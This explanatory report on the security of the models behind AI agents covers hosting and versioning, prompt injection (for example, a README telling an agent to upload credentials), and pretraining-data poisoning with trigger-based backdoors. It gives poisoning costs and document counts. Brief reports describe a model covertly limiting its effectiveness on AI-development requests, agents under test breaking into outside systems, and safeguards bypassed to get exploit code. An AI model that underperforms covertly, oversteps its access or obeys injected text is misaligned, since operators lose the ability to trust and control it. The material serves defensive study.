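# Security of the foundation model inside AI agents: model integrity, fine-tuning, inference endpoints, output variation and the limits of alignment guarantees

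## The model inside an agent, and how its faults become actions

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the commands the model outputs. For example, a developer types a request to a coding agent, which reads files, edits them and runs programs on the developer's machine until the job is done. The model is usually a foundation model, a large neural network trained on a broad body of text and used as the base for many products.

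The foundation-model layer of an AI agent consists of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the training that produced them, and the software and service that run them. An operator can rent the whole layer as a managed API, with the provider running the model on its own machines, or self-host by running downloaded weights on machines the operator controls. In both cases, the operator relies on a model that nobody can review line by line like source code. A fault in the model layer may come from an attacker, from ordinary training or from the service that delivers the model, and any such fault can lead the agent to run a command on a real machine.

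### One turn of a coding agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the loop with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model outputs a call to run the test suite. The agent runs the tests and reports three failures to the model. The model then outputs a call to read the source file and its test file. The loop continues until the model's output contains no call.

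The agent first builds a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It starts with standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message describing the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command may touch) and the working directory, and ends with the user's request. Each item has a role that determines its priority, from system at the top through developer and user to assistant at the bottom. This ranking works only to the extent that the model has learned to follow it.

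Software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

If only two tokens were possible, with logits 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. The serving software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", after which a model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Under plain sampling, the most likely word appears in fewer than half of the runs. Each sampled token becomes context for the next draw, so an unlucky early token can change everything after it. In a shell command,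 a difference of one or two tokens can mean deleting the folder above a build folder instead of the build folder itself.

The model's output is only text until software recognises part of it as a tool call, such as an item that names the tool "shell" and gives the command "cat README.md". On a self-hosted server, a parser does this. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the documentation of a popular open-source inference server, describes one mode in which the parser extracts calls from whatever the model wrote, and others in which the server blocks any token that would break the declared format. Newer versions of vLLM can enforce the format more widely. For named function calls, the documentation describes the result as "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". The same limit applies to all such checks, because a command that wipes a repository is as well-formed as one that lists its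 files.

"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*. The operator's application then extracts the arguments, performs the operation and sends the result back with the next request. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's own servers do this, and may go through several rounds before the application receives anything. A wrong output becomes a wrong action at this step, between the parser and the operating system. A person can decline to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with broad permissions has nobody to refuse a bad command unless its operator puts someone there. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers (external programs connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard), which must enforce their own limits.

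The agent appends the result to the prompt and repeats the loop, possibly hundreds of times before it returns to the user. A wrong action in the third pass therefore becomes part of the evidence the model uses in the fourth.

### How a model is made and delivered

Training starts with pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can continue a document but follows instructions poorly. Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, trains the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the training shifts the model toward the preferred ones. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever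 scored well, such as code that passed its tests. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and developers often mix or repeat its stages.

A model also learns to act during post-training. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories (recorded sequences of tool calls and results) that used Anthropic's own definitions for tools such as the command shell and the file editor. As with any other training data, someone has to produce these recordings.

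The finished weights go into a file. An inference server loads the file and answers requests at an endpoint, the network address where the agent sends its prompts. An attacker could exploit any step in this process, from the collection of web pages for training to the endpoint itself.

| Point | What happens there | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns from text gathered largely from the web | Anyone who can publish or edit pages the developer collects; an insider with access to the stored data |
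| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns from worked examples, including tool use | Whoever writes, sells or submits the examples |
| Preference training | Comparisons shift the model toward certain answers | Raters, and whoever holds the comparison data |
| Reinforcement learning | A scorer rewards successful attempts | Whoever writes the tasks or can alter the scorer; a badly designed score does harm with no attacker at all |
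| Weights file | The developer or a third party stores and distributes the weights | Whoever can replace the file or attach extra weights to it |
| Inference server | Software assembles the prompt, samples tokens and parses calls | The server's administrator, an intruder, the supplier of a software dependency |
| Endpoint | The agent exchanges text with a network address | The owner of the address, any intermediary on the way, anyone who can edit the agent's settings |

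The last row tends to get less attention than it deserves. Codex works with any endpoint that implements the expected interface, and a line in a configuration file selects which one. The server at that address, rather than the agent, decides how to arrange the prompt and what the top-ranked system message contains. Whoever runs a hostile endpoint can therefore put text above the operator's instructions, or return a tool call that no model produced, without changing the model's weights.

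Google's *Risks*, a catalogue within its Secure AI Framework, assigns each risk to the party able to mitigate it: the model's creator, the "consumer" who builds a product on it, or both. It assigns data poisoning and tampering with a model's source or weights to the creator alone, and tampering with deployment to both. It assigns rogue actions, Google's term for an agent's unintended actions, whether accidental or malicious, to the consumer alone. An operator who buys a model therefore cannot apply the main controls against poisoning but still has to deal with whatever a poisoned model does.

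### Integrity, backdoors and the arithmetic of repeated tries

A model has integrity if it is the intended model, nobody has altered it, and it is free of behaviour planted by an attacker. Evidence for one condition is weak evidence for the others. For example, a model file can match the developer's published checksum and still have behaviour that an outsider planted through the training data.

Poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. It can make the model worse overall, but the more worrying result is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, a file name or the presence of a certain tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a financial adviser agent whose trigger is a marker string found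 only in the production system's instructions. The agent gives sound advice in testing, where the string is absent, but after launch its advice tilts slightly toward certain securities, and no single recommendation looks wrong enough to investigate.

Researchers usually measure such behaviour by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. For a backdoor, the ASR means little without the rate of the same behaviour when the trigger is absent, since an effective backdoor produces the behaviour often with the trigger and almost never without it.

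A single attempt per prompt can also mislead, because outputs vary. Pass@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of k sampled outputs shows the behaviour in question. (The measure comes from tests of code-writing models, where the behaviour is a correct solution. In security work it is usually the harmful one.) Suppose each sample misbehaves with probability p, independently of the rest. One sample behaves with probability 1 − p, all k behave with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one failure is

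1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 32, the chance that none of the 32 samples fails is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 81%. With 14 samples, a failure is already more likely than not.

The result depends a good deal on the assumption that p is the same for every prompt. If one prompt in twenty always produces the bad behaviour and the other nineteen never do, the single-sample rate is again 5%, but Pass@32 is also 5%, because resampling changes nothing. Real test sets lie somewhere between these two cases, so a single-sample rate of 5% is compatible with a Pass@32 anywhere from 5% to 81%, and only repeated sampling can determine the actual value.

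The same formula gives an estimate of the risk within one long job. If one call in a thousand is harmful, an agent that makes 300 calls has about a 26% chance of making at least one harmful call. This estimate is rough because the calls are not independent. Each depends on the results of earlier calls, and one mistake may well make the next more likely.

### Prompt injection: a sound model misled by its input

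An agent can take a bad action even when its model is not at fault. Prompt injection is an attack in which text in the prompt causes the model to follow instructions that the agent's user or operator did not give or would not accept. Google attributes it to the blurry boundary between instructions and input data, which reach the model as one stream of tokens. The attack is direct when the attacker types the text and indirect when the agent picks it up from a document, email or web page. For example, an agent fixing auth.ts might open a README file that tells any AI assistant to first upload the credentials file to a certain address. The agent may do so even if the weights are exactly what the developer shipped and the endpoint serves them unaltered.

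Backdoors and injections can be distinguished by what removes them. Replacing the model with a verified clean copy removes a backdoor but not an injection, which is removed by deleting the sentence from the README. The two can look alike in a log, since a backdoor's trigger can also arrive in a file the agent reads. But an injected sentence has to state what the attacker wants, while a trigger can be a meaningless string because the instructions are already in the weights.

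This distinction is not strict, because how easily injected text sways a model depends partly on its training. Google therefore lists both creators and consumers as able to mitigate the risk. Google also counts jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to avoid, as a type of prompt injection. Chu instead treats jailbreaks as attacks on the model itself, and places indirect injection where tools return their results, because agents feed those results back into the prompt without marking them as untrusted. Chu's division is more useful for tracing a fault to its source.

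### Layered maps of agent security

Security engineers have long used threat checklists to examine a system part by part. The best known is probably Microsoft's STRIDE, whose categories include spoofing and tampering. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argued that these older lists leave out poisoned training data and the unpredictability of autonomous agents, and proposed a replacement called MAESTRO. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published MAESTRO in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers. The Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM) in Chu's survey also has seven layers, but they are different and their numbers do not match MAESTRO's.

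| Layer | MAESTRO (2025) | LASM (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundation models | Foundation |
| 2 | Data operations | Cognitive (planning and reasoning) |
| 3 | Agent frameworks | Memory |
| 4 | Deployment and infrastructure | Tool execution |
| 5 | Evaluation and observability | Multi-agent coordination |
| 6 | Security and compliance, cutting across the rest | Ecosystem (packages, tool servers, model files) |
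| 7 | Agent ecosystem | Governance |

Huang lists six threats to foundation models. Four affect the model's behaviour: adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make the model err), backdoors, poisoning of the training data, and "reprogramming", which turns the model to a malicious task. The other two threaten secrecy, because an attacker can copy a model by querying it or work out whether a given record was in its training data. The list omits providers that serve a different model from the one advertised, safety training that wears off in fine-tuning, and outputs that change from run to run. A community playbook for MAESTRO comes closer to covering these. Its questions for this layer cover whether the model is managed or self-hosted, whether anyone can fine-tune it, what alignment guarantees exist, and how non-deterministic its outputs are. The playbook credits OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system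 Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025).

Huang also asks analysts to look for attacks that move between layers. In one example, an intruder gets in through a flaw in the container infrastructure, writes false records into the agent's data store, and waits for the model to be trained on them in its next update.

The framework has since grown to ten layers in three domains in the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June. The alliance's companion architecture, *AI Agents* (2026), names the domains: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3); agency, environment and execution (layers 4 to 7); and governance and accountability (layers 8 to 10).

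LASM's main addition is to classify attacks by the time between planting them and the harm they cause. The harm can come within one call to the model, within a session, across sessions through stored memory, or with no such limit. A backdoor belongs to the last class, in a subgroup Chu calls dormant, because it stays in the weights until its trigger appears and leaves no trace in the agent's memory for an auditor to find. Chu made 144 classifications across 116 papers, with 63 in the first class and 18 in the last. These counts are approximate because one person did all the coding without an independent check.

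Chu defines the layers as strictly separate, and infers that a control confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. But LASM lists backdoors under Foundation, under Cognitive as "sleeper agents", and under Ecosystem as compromised model files. MAESTRO likewise puts data poisoning in both of its first two layers. This repetition does little harm in a checklist, where omitting a threat is worse than listing it twice, but it is evidence against treating the layers as natural categories.

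The MAESTRO layers are probably best treated as a checklist. They help an analyst check each component, including those run by another team or company, but are much weaker at explaining why something went wrong. Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, applied the original seven layers to two sets of incidents in which agents under test broke into outside systems. Both sets involved all seven layers, but Huang traced one mainly to a misconfigured network and the other to a model that searched for a way out, and the two lists of fixes hardly overlapped.

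## Managed API or self-hosted weights: who controls what

There are at least four common ways to run an agent's model, though the MAESTRO playbook distinguishes only between managed and self-hosted models. An operator can call the developer's own API, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It can use the same model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which runs a copy in Amazon's data centres. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot AI does with its Kimi models, the operator can also run the model on its own machines or pay another company to serve it.

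| Who can... | Developer's own API | Cloud platform reselling it | Third party serving open weights | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the weights | The developer | The developer; the customer cannot | Anyone, for the published file; only the host, for the copy in use | The operator |
| Change the model | The developer | The developer supplies versions; the platform deploys them | The host | The operator |
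| Fix the version | The customer, until the developer retires it | The customer, until the platform retires it | The customer, if the host allows it | The operator, indefinitely |
| See the prompts | The developer | The platform, and sometimes the developer | The host | The operator |
| Run safety classifiers | The developer | The platform | The host, if anyone | The operator, if anyone |
| Fine-tune | The customer, where the developer sells the service | The customer, where the platform sells the service | The customer, if the host accepts altered weights | The operator |

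Arrangements in the second column vary the most. AWS's *Data protection* says that on Bedrock, an Amazon team copies each model developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither prompts nor logs. The customer trusts Amazon with the prompts and the developer with the weights. But cloud companies do not always run the models they sell. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Microsoft Foundry among the platforms that Anthropic operates, and Amazon and Google each sell one Claude service that Anthropic runs and another that they run themselves.

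The terms can also change within months. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), when Anthropic released the model in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days with human review. By November Amazon had changed the terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps the data for up to 30 days, does any review itself and sends nothing to Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, Amazon keeps nothing.

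### One coding agent in three arrangements

The agent that was fixing the tests in auth.ts has access to a shell. Midway through the job, the model outputs a command to install a package that nobody on the team has heard of, and the agent runs it. The operator can discover this under any hosting arrangement if the agent logs its prompts, tool calls and results, but how far the operator can trace the cause depends on the arrangement.

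With the developer's own API, the operator can investigate odd behaviour only through the endpoint. It can send the same prompt a hundred times and count how often the odd command comes back, or run a fixed set of tasks every night to catch a change in behaviour. Neither test can distinguish between an unlucky sample, an update to the serving software and a fault in the weights. Some newer models also return less data for these tests. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities, the token-by-token figures that would allow a finer comparison than the text alone.

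The operator must therefore trust that the training data was clean, that the weights have not changed, that the developer handles the source code as promised, and that it treats this customer like any other. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that the provider of a remote model can change its behaviour at will and can even create special behaviour for particular users. In a mild case from June 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would, without notifying the user, limit its effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. After an outcry Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, as Willison (2026) relayed from a report in *Wired*. Customers knew about the policy from the documentation, but an agent's operator testing from outside would probably have seen only a somewhat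 worse model.

If a hosting company serves an open-weight model to the same agent, the operator can download the published weights, run the same prompt on rented machines and see whether the odd command appears about as often. If the command appears only at the host, the likely causes include a different model, a copy stored at lower precision to save money, and tampering. If it appears in both places, the cause is more likely in the weights or in something the agent read. But the host can still treat some requests differently from others, and it sees every file the agent sends, including any passwords in the code. The operator has to trust both the company that trained the model and the company that runs it.

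Self-hosting removes the second of these. The operator can check the file against the developer's published checksum, keep that exact copy, and replay the failed step with the same software and settings. If its own machines are sound, it can rule out a silent update, a substituted model and an outsider reading the prompts, but not a backdoor planted in training. In Rescorla's example, which fits this agent closely, someone could tune a coding model to write insecure code only when it works for certain organisations. Since models make mistakes anyway, the insecure code may look like an ordinary error even if the operator catches it.

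A self-hosting operator investigating an incident also has to consider whether an intruder got in through a flaw in its own inference server. No provider's security team is looking for such flaws.

### Version numbers and what they fix

An agent's behaviour can change even if its operator changes nothing. *Instability in foundation model behaviour*, part of a risk framework from FINOS, a non-profit for open-source software in finance, warns that providers may silently change versions and that customers may not pin the version they tested. Pinning a version means naming it exactly in each request, often by date, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

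The naming conventions are confusing enough to cause mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version although it has no date, while claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated version. OpenAI says openly that the model behind its "chat-latest" name changes. It introduced the name in May 2026, had replaced the model three times by early October, and recommends other models for production use. On Microsoft's cloud, customers choose whether each standard deployment upgrades when a new default version appears, upgrades when its current version expires, or never upgrades automatically. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default.

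Pinning a model ID also leaves parts of the service free to change. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but it reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model, and acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, three days after releasing them, and kept the same model names. It announced the fix and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that operates a browser from screenshots could have started clicking in different places after the fix, and an operator who did not read the changelog would not have known why.

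### Retirement

Every pinned version on a managed service eventually stops working. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants and image models, while previews may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 of a shutdown on 11 December, six months later. On its schedule, however, GPT-4.1 gets only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, with no reason stated. Perhaps OpenAI no longer counts it as an ordinary generally available model. Operators therefore need to check the date for their own model rather than assume six months.

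Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to the model began to fail on 30 November. Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates, so a model can disappear from one supplier before another. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model along with its base model, and it is closing the fine-tuning service that customers would use to make a replacement.

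Retirement is a security matter because it replaces a model whose faults the operator has had time to learn with one whose faults are unfamiliar. Sixty days may be enough to check that a new model writes working code, but it is a short time to find out how often the model runs a destructive command if the rate is one in several thousand. Under Microsoft's policies, an agent on automatic upgrade keeps working after the retirement date with a model that perhaps nobody has tested in that agent, while an agent whose operator has opted out gets errors. Errors are probably the better outcome if the agent has a shell.

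### The withdrawal of June 2026

None of these notice periods helped customers of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order concerning both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

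The order was a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

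The department had fairly regularly used such "is-informed" letters, private notices that a particular export needs a licence, for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented and noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found they could do the same. This is Anthropic's account, and without the government's reasons there is little to compare it with.

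The government lifted the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to that model on 1 July, with access through the cloud platforms to follow as quickly as possible.

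When the service returned, Anthropic had added a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This particularly affects coding agents, because a debugging request to Fable 5 in July was more likely to be flagged than the same request on 11 June, and a different model would then answer it.

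The withdrawal had no close precedent, but it was not the only government intervention of the summer. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, then opened it to API customers on 9 July. This delayed a new model but did not disrupt anything already running. An operator can prepare for an interruption like the Anthropic one by testing the agent in advance with a second model from a different developer, or with open weights it already has on disk. Switching to an untested model in a hurry can turn a loss of service into a security problem.

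### What self-hosting removes and adds

Managed API customers whose agents do security work risk having their access suspended, whereas self-hosting operators have no provider account to lose. OpenAI monitors API traffic for suspicious activity on models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, and can cut off access while it reviews a case. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says legitimate research may occasionally trigger this. If the customer has not labelled requests with an identifier for each end user, the suspension can cover the whole organisation, so one person's penetration test could stop every agent the company runs. Providers may also respond by switching models. When GPT-5.3-Codex was new, OpenAI used the less capable GPT-5.2 for coding-agent traffic that looked high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

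The same monitoring also protects the operator, and self-hosting removes that protection too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checks agents' work for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer and user intend. In the newer Responses API, the system can raise alerts, and it can halt a conversation if the requests preserve context in certain ways. It doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. An operator running its own model has to build its own monitoring, or an agent that starts probing the company network will go unnoticed until someone reads the logs.

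In exchange, the weights stay the same until the operator replaces them, and the prompts can stay inside the operator's own network. A provider that intends to keep data private can still suffer a breach or be ordered to hand the data over. Rescorla gives the example of a court ordering OpenAI to hand over more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*. But self-hosting protects only the party that does it. If a software vendor runs the model on its own servers, its customers' data is private from the model's developer but not from the vendor.

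Self-hosting mainly adds work. FINOS's *Tampering with the foundational model* counts graphics processor firmware, the operating system and machine-learning libraries as parts of the model's supply chain, along with the training data and model updates. A managed provider has to secure the parts of that list used to serve the model. A self-hosting operator takes on that job and must also vet the model files, patch the inference server, control who can reach the endpoint and configure the parser that turns text into commands. A large company may do this well, but a team of three that downloads a model over a weekend will probably do it worse than a managed provider would.

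Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers partly to prevent copying. An intruder can still steal the file, and anyone with an account can copy part of the model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation is hard to distinguish from normal traffic. Rescorla compares just over 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot AI with the more than 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI reportedly served in 2025. The whole campaign would equal about 0.15% of one day's queries at that volume. Theft and distillation breach confidentiality, cost the developer money and may give attackers a copy to practise on, but they do not change what the original model outputs to anyone's agent. With open weights, only the operator's own fine-tuning is left to steal, and it may contain memorised private data.

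### The case for each arrangement

The developer's own API gives users access to the strongest models without having to run them. In July 2026, Rescorla put the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, roughly six months to a year behind the best closed models, though some recent releases were competitive on particular tasks. A small team without security staff probably benefits more from the provider's patching and monitoring than it would from the control it gives up.

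A cloud platform suits an organisation that already trusts Amazon, Microsoft or Google with its data and wants its model under the same contract and access rules. On Bedrock, for example, an administrator can prevent every project in the company from allowing data retention. The company then cannot use models that require retention, including Fable 5, unless Amazon grants an exemption. AWS may also suspend access for customers who break its terms or do not answer its questions, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

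A third-party host of open weights is the easiest option to replace, since another host can serve the same model. The operator needs no hardware and can compare the served model with a reference copy, as described above. An operator who never makes that comparison has only the host's word for which model is running. That may be acceptable for an agent that summarises public documents, but it seems inadequate for an agent with a shell on a machine that holds credentials.

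Self-hosting makes most sense where code or data cannot leave the operator's premises, or where the operator needs to keep the same model for years because each replacement requires another expensive approval. It also gives researchers investigating a failure the best chance of reproducing it.

Rescorla argues that both hosted and open-weight models from trusted developers should remain available. Nobody can establish that a model is free of malice by examining it, even with all the training data, so a buyer's confidence has to rest largely on who trained it. Self-hosting removes the need to trust the host but not the trainer, so it offers limited protection if the only good open-weight models come from developers the buyer does not trust. The most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese laboratories, which Rescorla considers a problem for American and European users, especially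 in national security work. The remedy would be for Western governments and companies to produce good open-weight models themselves, as they have funded open-source software.

The main objection is that nobody can recall published weights. An attacker can remove their safety training, and no provider monitors their use or can close the attacker's account. Rescorla accepts this, but replies that capable open-weight models are already so widely available that restricting them would not keep them from determined attackers. The reply is convincing for models no more capable than those already published, but weaker for more capable ones, because each improvement in open-weight models also makes attackers more capable, as Rescorla acknowledges.

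## Backdoors planted through pretraining data

Even an honest developer can unknowingly train a backdoor into a model, because most pretraining text comes from web pages written by strangers. Experiments since 2024 have shown that a small amount of malicious text can plant a backdoor, and one from October 2026 produced an agent that outputs an attacker's command. The models in that experiment were far smaller than those behind most commercial agents, so it is unclear how well the result applies to larger models.

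### From a web page to a training set

Developers usually start building a pretraining set with a crawl, a bulk copy of web pages that software makes by following links. Common Crawl, the best-known public archive, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training set for the open Olmo 3 models, and all of those in FineWeb, another popular set. Developers then use software to extract the text from each page, remove duplicates and filter out pages that look like junk. The remaining text is too much for people to read, so anyone who can put text on a crawled page has some chance of getting it into a model's training data.

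Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to land in the site's regular snapshots. The snapshot keeps such an edit even if volunteers soon revert it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) combines this estimate with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an earlier Olmo training set and concludes that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of the set through Wikipedia alone.

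In the newer Dolma 3, only 0.067% of documents come from Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random crawled page ends up in the training data as a product of three factors:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

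Graf and colleagues first measured the share of pages with comments in a sample of 181,857 pages. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of such pages. About 72% of the poisoned comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed Dolma 3's filters for formatting, language and quality. At these rates, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comment sections. Both numbers are probably too low, because the researchers posted nothing on live websites, where logins and spam filters would stop some comments.

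Attackers cannot plant text in the training set through advertisements on other people's pages, because Common Crawl saves each page before its advertisements load.

### How a model learns a trigger

If a few hundred pretraining documents contain a strange phrase followed by gibberish, each one shifts the weights to make gibberish more probable after that phrase. Clean documents almost never contain the phrase, so they do little to undo this. But they contain vast amounts of nearly everything else, which keeps the model's predictions normal wherever the phrase is absent.

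Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, have traced one such trigger inside a model. Godey, Antoun and colleagues planted a harmless backdoor in *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French-English models, so that three Latin words switch the output from English to French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues found that the models detect the phrase within the first quarter of their layers. The signal then passes partly through the same components that select the output language for ordinary text. This overlap may be one reason that planting the backdoor disturbs so little else in the model.

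Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that the trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. It still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other possible word orders, but scrambling the pieces within the words disabled it. In many of the model's middle layers, a classifier trained to recognise French did not detect the coming switch.

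Enough poison does make a model worse in general. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. For a text of N tokens to which the model assigned probabilities p(1) to p(N), it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(i))

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. Poisoning raised perplexity by a relative amount of roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. Damage to general quality therefore depends on the poisoned share, and backdoor experiments use smaller shares than this study did, which helps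 explain why backdoored models score normally on benchmarks.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Until late 2025, researchers also measured the attacker's poisoned text as a share of the training data, typically 0.1%. This was reassuring for large models, because 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share was the right measure.

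The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight set-ups. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the training data, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The attack was a denial of service, intended to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

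To measure the attack's success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They considered the output noticeably degraded if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

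The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. Its 250 poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour, switching from English to German, on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from the middle of training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned samples. The attack success rate (ASR) again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on, and the models rarely switched language without the trigger. Packing many poisoned samples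 into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. In one variant with fully poisoned batches, reaching a high ASR took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 samples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour under one set of conditions.

Further training on clean data slowly weakened the Pythia backdoors over at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how the poisoned data had been spread through training, but Souly and colleagues had only three cases to compare and drew no general rule.

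The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language switch to succeed more than 80% of the time across the same range of clean data. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Within a set of 1,000 examples, changing it reduced the number needed from 90 to 20.

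### Survival through safety training

Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. A backdoor must also survive post-training to threaten users, and the evidence on whether backdoors survive it has shifted several times.

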